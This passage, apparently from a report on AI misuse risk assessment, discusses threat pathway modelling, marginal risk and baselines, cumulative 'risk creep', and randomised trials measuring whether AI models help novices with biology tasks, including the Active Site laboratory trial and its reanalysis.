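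Murray and colleagues keep splitting the path into smaller steps until an expert can estimate each one and the model includes every way AI might help. They avoid steps whose outcome would send the attacker down a different path, and they do not count the same failure twice. They also do not split a step if good data exist for its outcome. For example, if a bank knows what share of people pay after receiving such a letter, there is little point in guessing at the beliefs that led them to pay.

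The way analysts divide a pathway can also affect how people judge it. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, found that people considered a branch more important when it appeared as two branches. An analyst who splits the steps involving AI more finely than the rest may therefore make AI look more important without adding any evidence.

Whether finer splitting leads to better estimates is disputed. SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) splits nine kinds of cyberattack into ATT&CK steps. In a public exchange about this approach, a critic argued that it would be better to describe an AI model to cybersecurity experts and ask them directly how much damage it would do in a year. The critic mainly worried that step-by-step risk models leave out important effects. For example, the number of attacks may jump once they become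 profitable, and defenders may spend much more once they start losing money.

The modellers replied that experts in their workshops had found narrow questions easier to answer and agree on, and they cited older research in which splitting a question improved people's judgements. They also wanted to know which steps the risk came from, and a single overall figure cannot show that. But they conceded that the improvement in judgements might disappear when they combined the answers, partly because their models treat all the quantities as independent.

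The critic disputed that easy agreement is an advantage. Experts who agree about every step but disagree about the total must disagree about how the steps fit together, and the organisers hide that disagreement by choosing the structure themselves. This argument seems right. The critic would still collect answers to narrow questions, but would give them to experts as evidence for an overall judgement. Neither side had a direct comparison of the two methods on AI misuse, so the dispute remains open.

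Multiplying estimates for each phase of an attack can give a very different result from testing the whole attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the chance that an attacker with a very capable model completes a certain kind of network attack. Multiplying the phase estimates gives 0.084, while evidence from tests of the whole attack gives 0.60, about seven times as much. An analyst who only multiplied the phase estimates would have missed this gap. The paper uses the higher figure and leaves the gap as an open question. The phase estimates may understate the attacker's chances, or the tests may have been easier than attacking a real network.

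### Extra steps, missing routes and absent defenders

A pathway that includes steps the attacker could skip can make an attack look harder than it is. Suppose an analyst lists "build a website for the repairs company" as a step in the letter fraud. A website would make the company more believable, but many pensioners would never look for one. If the analyst treats the step as required, a test showing that the assistant builds poor websites will look like evidence of safety. Murray and colleagues exclude such "nice to haves". An analyst can use the definition of a minimal cut set to check for them, by crossing out the step and asking whether the harm could still happen. Templates make this mistake more likely, because an analyst with seven phases to fill will usually find something to put in each.

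Leaving out an alternative route has the same effect and is harder to notice. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people were quite insensitive to what was missing from a fault tree, so a reviewer who reads only the finished diagram may not notice the gap. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky criticises the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive and gave him a 2% chance of the Republican nomination. Trump won it, though one upset does not show that the method is wrong. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman responds to the objection that such lists ignore alternative routes. He had estimated the chance of reviving a person frozen after death and thought it reasonable to require every stage because he could see only one plausible route. That defence works only if the analyst has looked hard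 for other routes, and it is weaker for misuse because the attacker is looking for them too.

Past attacks are a useful guide to what attackers can do, but relying on them can lead analysts to miss new kinds of attack. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that companies find worst cases by studying precedents such as NotPetya, a destructive software attack in 2017. Murray and colleagues start with 560 possible combinations of actor, target and type of attack, and narrow them down partly by asking which have been common. They keep a few novel ones, including attacks that might become possible only because AI can make attempts on a much larger scale. This is a sensible precaution, but it covers only the novel attacks that someone has thought of.

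Many published pathways also stop too early. Touzet and colleagues find that public examples do not usually cover the whole chain from a dangerous ability to the harm. A pathway for letter fraud that ended with a convincing letter would leave out the bank, the suspicious daughter and the police, who are the people most likely to stop the fraud.

A fixed list of the attacker's steps leaves out what defenders learn between attempts. Hutchins and his co-authors illustrate this learning with three attempts by one group of intruders over seven months. In the first, defenders block the delivery and discover a software exploit they had never seen. The intruders later return with a new means of delivery that gets past the earlier defences, but they reuse the exploit, which the defenders can now recognise. By the third attempt, the defenders have protection at most phases. An analyst who gave each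 attempt the same chance of success would overestimate what the group could achieve. Such learning offers much less protection against a mass-casualty attack, where the first success may cause all the harm.

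## Baselines and marginal risk

A threat pathway shows how an attempt could succeed, but people could follow many of these pathways before AI existed. To find a model's marginal risk, an analyst subtracts the risk that threat actors would pose without it, in the baseline:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk in the baseline

Total risk, which some writers call absolute risk, is the harm expected if a model is released, and marginal risk is the part of that harm that the release adds. Suppose swindlers would defraud 800 pensioners by letter next year if a developer released its writing assistant, and 780 if it didn't. If each victim loses £500, the total risk is £400,000 for the year and the marginal risk is £10,000. The marginal risk can therefore be small even when the total risk to pensioners is large.

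The increase in risk is better stated as an amount than as a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### The 2024 framework and its successors

Marginal risk became prominent in AI policy through a dispute about open-weight models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defined it as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. The paper turned this comparison into six steps. Several of the same researchers had proposed the comparison in an earlier policy brief, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024).

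An analyst first describes the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. They then establish how much of this harm already happens without open models and what defences exist. Next, they look for evidence that open models add to the risk, assess how easily defenders could respond, and state their uncertainties and assumptions. Skipping the early steps can reverse the conclusion. For example, an analyst might judge an open model dangerous because it gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, without checking how much of that information is already on the internet.

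Kapoor and colleagues assessed marginal risk in two cases. They judged it low for the use of AI to find flaws in software, because attackers already had automated tools for this, defenders could use similar tools with better access to their own systems, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, but open image models let people with no editing skill produce them cheaply, and there were already known victims.

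The assessment of software flaws is based on the models of early 2024 and rests on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. It needs redoing because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI agents that find previously unknown flaws.

The researchers also checked seven earlier misuse studies against the six steps of their framework and found that only one covered them all. They thought the other six studies could not show on their own that open models had added to the risk, though they did not call those studies wrong. They acknowledged that the framework does not weigh the benefits of release against the added risk and cannot cover harms that nobody has thought of.

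Policy documents soon adopted the idea. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advised policymakers to focus on whether AI models pose risks beyond those society is used to from earlier technologies such as search engines. Bommasani had co-led the 2024 paper, so this is not an independent endorsement. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the draft NIST guidance, applies only to marginal risk. It asks developers to measure that risk against the tools threat actors already have, including existing AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents marginal risk, relative to existing models or other technologies, as one way to assess open-weight releases, but warns that it is complex to estimate.

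These similar definitions can lead to different answers. Under the draft NIST guidance, a new model that is no better than a free one adds no marginal risk, though it might add a great deal compared with a search engine. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with any such baseline.

### One assistant, four baselines

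The invented figures below all describe the same writing assistant, which brings the number of thefts to 800 a year.

| Baseline | Thefts a year in the baseline | Thefts a year the assistant appears to add |
|---|---|---|
| No digital tools | 100 | 700 |
| Internet search | 300 | 500 |
| AI models available last year | 700 | 100 |
| Models free to download today | 780 | 20 |

The assistant looks dangerous when compared with having no tools and almost harmless when compared with free models. All four figures are correct, but they measure different things. Comparing the assistant with no tools shows how much digital technology contributes, which is seldom useful because nearly every swindler has a phone. Comparing it with internet search isolates the contribution of AI, and experiments often do this by giving one group only the internet. The comparison with last year's AI models shows how quickly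 the risk is growing, and the comparison with free models shows what this release would change.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* divides baselines into "pre-AI" ones, such as the technology of 2023, and "post-AI" ones, which include the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers don't consistently say which they use. When the Frontier Model Forum compared its members' policies in June 2025, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model, before considering safeguards. Microsoft compared models with current tools, including open-weight models. Meta looked for outcomes that nobody could achieve with existing tools, including other companies' leading models. Amazon's policy gives internet search as an example of an existing tool, but *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues,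 2025) notes that the policy's wording might also cover other AI models. On the figures above, Amazon could therefore follow its policy and report either 500 extra thefts or 20.

The right baseline also depends on the threat actor. A gang with its own programmer can run a free model, so the last row describes it well. A lone scammer who has only ever used a search engine may be closer to the second row, even though he could in principle use a free model.

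A model's assessed marginal risk can change when the baseline moves, even if the model stays the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. An assistant judged dangerous compared with today's open models could therefore be judged harmless within a year because the open models have caught up. The model itself may also change. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model whose safety protections users can weaken through further training, and concludes that a comparison on the day of release cannot determine how much harm will follow.

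### How small steps add up

The main objection to marginal risk concerns these moving baselines. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer may release a model that adds only a little to the risk.
2. The developer measures the addition against whatever is already available.
3. Each released model becomes part of what is available when the next developer makes the comparison.
4. The additions accumulate.
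5. Total risk can therefore climb to an intolerable level without any release failing the test.

Suppose an increase of 20 thefts a year counts as small. If ten developers each release four models in a year and every model adds 20 thefts, the annual total doubles from 800 to 1,600, even though each developer can truthfully report a small increase for each release. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep", and Williams and colleagues compare it to a frog that fails to notice the water heating up.

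Developers could also pass the test by releasing models in smaller steps, as the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* argues. Instead of releasing one model that would add 100 thefts, a developer could release five successive versions that add 20 each. A limit on how fast risk may rise would prevent this, but the post's author had not seen anyone propose one.

The premise that released models stay available is true of open weights but less certain for commercial services, which their providers can restrict or withdraw. The weakest premise is that the additions accumulate. A swindler with a good free assistant gains little from a second, equivalent one, so forty such assistants would not add 800 thefts. The total keeps rising only if new models are better than the old ones or reach people the old ones did not. Both seem likely while AI is improving, so the objection is serious, although simple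 addition probably overstates the rise.

Overlap between models causes a different problem, because each developer's marginal contribution to the risk can be small even when the total risk is very high. A commenter on the LessWrong post imagined three developers, each with an 80% chance of building an AI system able to kill everyone. The first such system built has a 90% chance of doing so. The chance of disaster is 89.3% with all three developers and 86.4% with only two, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The commenter was describing uncontrolled AI, but the same arithmetic applies to misuse.

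Williams and colleagues describe a similar case from the law. A man works in five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to make him ill. Each owner could argue that better precautions at their mine alone would not have prevented his illness. Some courts would still hold every owner liable.

### When an equivalent is already available

Developers can reply that restricting one model achieves little if threat actors can use another just as good. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety policies in October 2025 took competitors' models into account. OpenAI's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe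 harm. It also promised to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic had a similar clause, on the grounds that its own addition to the risk would be small, and said it would press the US government to reduce the total risk.

The reply is partly right. If the swindler already has a free assistant that writes equally good letters, refusing to serve him protects nobody, and stricter refusals may inconvenience honest customers. But according to Williams and colleagues, this holds only if he knows about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using both. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. For example, he might use one model to write letters and another, better at conversation, to answer the people who reply.

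A developer who argues that an equivalent model is already available elsewhere needs to know what that model can do and how well protected it is, and usually cannot see either from outside. The argument is therefore most convincing when the equivalent is a well-known free model that runs on an ordinary computer. It is much less convincing when the equivalent is a competitor's commercial service, because the competitor might strengthen its safeguards the following week.

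*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparing a new leading model with every other available model, because poorly safeguarded models that can cause significant harm are already widespread. Including competitors' *future* models in the comparison would be worse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a competing developer would prevent it from becoming the least careful company, but would still allow it to be almost as careless as that developer.

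### Tracking the total as well

The objection and the reply are partly about different decisions. A small marginal risk can be a good reason to allow one release, but it doesn't show whether the total risk is tolerable. If the total is too high, the remedy may be a measure outside any single model, such as a longer hold on payments to strangers.

Comparing a new system with what already exists can keep risk from creeping upwards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Such a rule tends to hold total risk steady or reduce it when new systems replace old ones, as new trains often do. New AI models are usually added to those already in use, so total risk could rise even if each model met the rule.

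Some industries also set limits on the risk itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives the example of US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which do not measure how likely harm is or define how much of it is acceptable.

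A fixed historical baseline would make the accumulation of risk visible, because every new model's figure would include the increases since the baseline date. But the Frontier Model Forum worries that such a baseline could handicap careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* more modestly recommends that developers say which kind of baseline they use, be more open about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. This would help readers interpret a developer's claims, but someone would still have to add up the risk from all developers, and no single company has the information to do that.

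### Baselines for rare harms

An analyst of letter fraud can start estimating the baseline from police and bank records. Mass-casualty attacks have been so rare that records of them provide very little information about the baseline. If a certain kind of attack had a 10% probability each year, there would still be about a 4% chance of seeing none in 30 years (0.9³⁰). Thirty years without an attack therefore doesn't firmly rule out an annual probability of 10%, and it is also consistent with one in 10,000. If an AI model doubled the annual probability, the increase would be ten percentage points in the first case and one hundredth of a percentage point in the second.

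Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk generally easier to measure than total risk, since a comparison can be meaningful even when the underlying probabilities are uncertain. This is true of task performance, because researchers can test whether people do better with a model even if they don't know how often anyone attempts an attack. But they need the baseline probability to convert that improvement into expected harm.

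Nuclear engineers can often use historical failure rates for components, but according to the Frontier Model Forum, AI developers' estimates are mostly qualitative, and the numbers they give often come from experts. Murray and colleagues build their baselines from historical frequencies where these exist, along with case studies and incident reports, and have at least one specialist review each scenario in full.

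*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* defines marginal risk as the risk added when every threat actor in the scenario uses AI fully, compared with a baseline of no significant AI use. The result is closer to an upper bound than to a forecast for next year, when some attackers will still be working without AI. The baseline is becoming harder to observe because recent crime records already include criminals who use AI. Analysts have to rely on records from older years, when both targets and defences were different. If attacks have become more common since then, the cause may be AI, a war or more valuable targets, and a handful of cases is too few to tell these causes apart.

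## Uplift and the trials that measure it

Uplift is the improvement a model brings over the baseline. Researchers measure it by giving the model to some people but not to others, setting everyone the same tasks and comparing their performance. The main public trials relevant to misuse have been in biology, and their results range from no detectable effect to a very large one.

### What counts as uplift

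Performance can improve in several ways. With the writing assistant, the swindler might persuade a larger share of the people he writes to (a higher success rate), produce his letters in a tenth of the time (speed), or make fewer mistakes that a suspicious daughter would notice (quality). He might also fool a company's accounts department, which he could never have done alone (a harder target). A trial can easily measure one of these improvements and miss another. A trial that counts only successes won't detect that a model saves people weeks of work, and one that sets a single fixed task can't show whether the model makes harder tasks possible.

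Organisations define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK AI Security Institute counts only the help AI gives bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI seldom uses the term, and when it does, it means the improvement from one version of a model to the next, with no human involved. The guidelines also point out that "uplift" implies an improvement, although a trial may find that people perform worse with a model.

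Even when a trial records only success or failure, researchers can express the uplift in three ways. Suppose 5% of people succeed without AI and 17% succeed with it. The difference is 12 percentage points, and the ratio of the two rates is 3.4. Researchers also often report the odds ratio. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the odds ratio is (0.17 ÷ 0.83) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.95), or about 3.9. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the rates when success is rare, but can be much larger when success is common.

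The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology procedure, compared with people who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", which treats odds as probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the AI group did, which is only 2.7 times as likely. The article also quotes the institute's finding that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have an AI model. This finding alone doesn't show how much the model helped, because some novices might have succeeded without one.

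A randomised trial assigns people at random to work with or without the model. Comparing scammers who already use AI with those who don't would be misleading, because the AI users might also be younger, better organised or more determined. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has thought to measure. If the AI group then does better by more than chance would explain, the model is the likely cause. In most trials the other group can use the internet, so the baseline is web search.

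### The first studies, in early 2024

Two early studies tested planning and research. One, RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), had small teams plan a hypothetical attack, some with the internet alone and some with an AI model as well. Experts scored the plans of twelve main teams for biological and operational feasibility, according to an online summary, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability*. The plans written with AI were statistically no better than the others, and the experts considered none of the plans viable.

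OpenAI had 100people, half biologists with doctorates and half students, work individually to find the key information for a specific misuse scenario. It concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. Walsh (2024) points out that the experiment tested access to information, not the ability to create a threat. Critics also objected to a statistical correction that made it harder for any result to count as significant. Such corrections protect against flukes when researchers make many comparisons, but also make real effects easier to miss.

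The models in both studies are long obsolete. Neither study asked anyone to do laboratory work, where practical skill might matter more than information.

### The Active Site laboratory trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested practical work in the summer of 2025 and described the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026. The nonprofit recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions.

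The trial randomly assigned 76 people to a group with only the internet and 77 to a group that also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Active Site blocked AI tools on the internet group's devices and network, including the AI summaries in search engines. Four people in that group still reported using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

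The participants attempted five tasks. Three of them formed a core series that modelled how someone might make a virus from its known genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to choose their own methods and materials. The scientists who graded the results did not know which group each result came from. Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of all three core tasks as their main measure of success.

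By that measure AI made no significant difference. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, and five in the internet group (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account, gives the rates for each task:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
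| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |

So few people completed the core sequence that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

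The trial was too small for a sequence this hard. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The clearest sign that AI helped was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates fell just short of the usual standard for significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, and this difference was significant. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because dropping out was not random and the researchers tested several tasks in two sets of participants.

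### Intermediate steps and the pooled estimate

The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The AI group did better on every step except the final step of assembling DNA. (Active Site's plain-language account gives the result as 16 steps out of 17.) Doing better on 21 of 22 steps is much weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses, because people must pass the earlier steps to reach the later ones, so a lead at the start of a task tends to persist. A statistical analysis that allowed for this order estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

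Getting further with a task could matter even to someone who doesn't finish it within the trial's eight weeks, because an actor with a year might eventually complete it. But the remaining steps may be the ones where AI helps least, as seems to have happened with assembling DNA.

Because there were few successes, the researchers fitted one model to all five tasks, assuming that AI's effects on them were related. They estimated that AI would make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. That estimate is higher than the observed ratio of 0.79 because the model also uses the AI group's better results on other tasks.

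If 6.6% is the true rate without AI, multiplying it by 1.32 gives about 9%, and using the top of the interval gives between 15% and 16%. The researchers chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they registered in advance. Still, the analysis makes an effect as large as the one they had planned for look unlikely.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, although doing so might have helped them troubleshoot. This may not explain much about their results, however, because neither heavier use of AI nor uploading more pictures predicted success at growing cells.

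### What forecasters had predicted

Most people who predicted the results expected AI to help far more than it did. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median predictions were that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence.

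The superforecasters came closest, with median forecasts of 8% without AI and 16% with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, mainly because they overestimated how well novices would do with or without AI. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, which is close to the pooled estimate, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply that it would double. Both comparisons are uncertain because there were only 17 virologists.

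*Forecasting Social Science*, an analysis of predictions about 100 research projects, found that forecasters on average overestimate experiments' effects, but that their average prediction is still a good guide to which effects will be larger.

The forecasters changed their estimates of danger only slightly when they learned the results. They had also estimated the probability that a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. Among the 65 who answered a second survey, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them.

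Parry and colleagues then asked the forecasters what a future trial would have to find to change their minds. If 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would thus roughly double the estimate, presumably because an outbreak depends on much more than novices' laboratory skill. The forecasters expected a repeat trial to find less than this, predicting that 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

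### The reanalysis of November 2026

The trial did not establish why AI had helped so little. The novices might have lacked practical skill that no written advice could supply, or the advice might have been wrong. The original data on assembling DNA seemed to favour the first explanation. Before any practical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection. The researchers had recorded that 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who asked for materials asked for the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, so most of the failures appeared to happen during the practical work.

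Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked this against the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Many of the 56 people had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and four more used the right pieces with an unsuitable method. The other 29 could have succeeded at the practical work, and 12 of them did.

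The success rate for the practical step therefore rises from 12 in 56, or 21%, to 12 in 29, or 41%. The second figure is probably a little too high, because people who chose the right pieces may have been more capable or more careful than the other 31. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people, or 32% of the AI group, would have completed the task, compared with the 18% of the internet group who did. Bad advice could therefore have hidden a substantial effect on this task, though 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed.

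The reanalysis found that the models of mid-2025 had made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The newer models also gave better answers to vague or badly written questions, which matters for novices who don't know what to ask. Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND conclude that a trial with newer models could find greater uplift. That seems likely for choosing materials. It is less clear that newer models would help more people complete the whole core sequence, since fewer than one in five people in either group produced a virus. The reanalysis also adds to a dispute over how much protection tacit knowledge provides.

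### A computer-based trial with a different result

A trial by Scale AI, SecureBio and others found a large uplift with models of the same generation. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* covers eight sets of biology tasks done entirely on a computer, some taking up to 13 hours. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding tasks, and most did only one.

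*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to about 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts without AI scored 22%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so extra time may explain some of the novices' advantage over them.

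AI made no clear difference on one of the eight sets of tasks, a long virology exercise on which the internet group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. Everyone in that exercise received the paper describing its central method. The researchers suspect that this removed much of the need for AI, because participants no longer had to find the method. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result is hard to interpret.

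The models often scored higher alone than novices did with AI. On a test of molecular biology, for example, models alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. On a set of very hard general questions, however, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 21% for the best model alone.

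If a task needs only a computer, an actor could hand all of it to a model. A trial that measures how well people use AI may then understate what they could get from it, and the model's score when working alone may be a better guide. Laboratory work still requires the actor to do things by hand, so human skill is harder to leave out of the assessment.

Only ten people answered this trial's written questions, so many of the results depend on a few individuals, however many questions they answered. These ten alternated between conditions in a fixed order instead of being randomly assigned. Some participants also had experience in testing AI models or writing prompts, which an ordinary novice would lack.

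### Why the two trials disagree

Chance in the laboratory study is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If AI had multiplied the odds of completing the core sequence by 4.16, about 23% of the AI group would have finished, but only 5.2% did. The studies' designs differ in several ways that could explain the rest.

The most obvious difference is the kind of work. A novice can score full marks on a written question by copying a correct answer from a model, but a novice with correct instructions in the laboratory can still contaminate the cells or misjudge whether they look healthy. Bad advice on a written question loses a mark, while in the laboratory it may waste several days before the novice discovers the mistake.

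Scoring also affects how much uplift a trial finds. The computer-based trial marked each question or task separately, so help with any one of them raised the average. The laboratory trial's main measure required success at three tasks, so AI's help in growing cells could not make up for a failure to assemble DNA.

The participants' skill at using AI may also have differed between the two trials. Active Site gave everyone four hours of general AI training before its trial. The people who did the coding tasks in the other trial could already program, and their largest gain was on a task where the average score was 78% with AI and 17% without.

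AI seems to have helped people grow cells, which the researchers had expected to depend heavily on practical skill. It often failed to help them choose pieces of DNA, even though that step is purely computational. These results don't fit well with the idea that AI helps with computer work but not with practical work. A test made up of well-written questions can miss failures like those in choosing DNA, because real novices ask vague questions and leave out information that the model needs.

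### One final result or many measurements

A much smaller study is a reason not to rely on a single measure of success. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave a standard three-day procedure to ten employees at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had no laboratory experience. Five had the internet, and the other five also had a ChatGPT model. Three people in the AI group finished on the first attempt, compared with one in the internet group. If AI had made no difference, the AI group would still have come out ahead by at least that much about one time in four by chance.

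The final count also depends on how success is defined. After second attempts, four people in the AI group and three in the internet group had completed every step, but a chemical test confirmed the right product for only three of the four in the AI group and two of the three in the internet group. Experts had also helped people who got stuck, so the rates don't measure what participants could have done without that help.

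Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend splitting a procedure into segments and letting participants attempt each one even if they failed the one before. Researchers could then record the time, errors and result for each segment to see where AI helps, and every participant would supply data on the later stages. The Active Site trial did this in part. It supplied the DNA for producing a virus, so participants who had failed to assemble DNA could still try to produce the virus, but they first had to succeed at growing cells.

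Watching participants work can reveal problems that counting successes would miss. In preparatory work at Los Alamos, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The researchers learned that instructions for specific machines were a weak point for novices using AI. They also saw that having a model refuse to give such instructions could be a safeguard.

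The Los Alamos team goes too far when it argues that people vary too much, and samples are too small, for formal significance tests to make much sense in uplift studies. A study of ten people can show how AI misleads a novice, but a developer deciding whether to add safeguards also needs to know how often people succeed with AI and how often they would have succeeded without it. Researchers can also collect detailed observations in a large randomised trial, as Active Site did. The reanalysis was possible only because Active Site had kept the notebooks and conversations.

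The team also recommends choosing a procedure that almost nobody can complete without AI, so that AI has room to show an effect. The risk, as the Active Site trial shows, is that the procedure is so hard that almost nobody completes it with AI either, and researchers learn very little from the final result. Pilot tests can help researchers find the right difficulty, although Active Site ran pilots and still misjudged it.

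### The 2026 guidelines and the cost of a trial

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* brings together standards from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. Its 33 guidelines rest on five principles, which amount to questions for anyone reading a trial:

- Does the test measure the ability that matters, or only something easy to score?
- Did the AI cause the difference between the groups?
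- Do the results apply to other people, tasks and models?
- Are the statistics strong enough for the conclusion?
- Could someone else check the work?

Some of the advice conflicts with other aims. The guidelines recommend keeping the same version of a model throughout a trial, so that everyone knows what the researchers tested. Active Site instead gave its participants new models as they came out, including GPT-5 in August 2025. This made the trial more realistic but made its results harder to attribute to any one model.

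The guidelines also recommend a threshold of P = 0.005 for claiming a new effect, instead of the customary 0.05. The result for growing cells among regular attenders (P = 0.025) would not meet it. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but with the same number of participants it also makes real effects easier to miss, which may be the worse error when the effect is help with a weapon. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* partly avoids this problem by advising researchers to emphasise the size of an effect and its uncertainty over whether it is statistically significant.

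Better trials will take time. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the people behind the Active Site trial said it had cost $1.9 million and taken four people more than a year. Four new leading models came out during the trial. According to the post, skilled staff are a greater obstacle than money, since good biology benchmarks can cost as much as a trial. One benchmark cost an estimated $0.4 million and another $2.9 million. Adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap once the participants are in place.

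METR's post proposes large trials about every six months, with benchmarks to cover the models released in between. This would work only if developers could strengthen a model's safeguards after a trial found a problem, so it would not suit open-weight models. Trials with teams of experts working on new designs would be even harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

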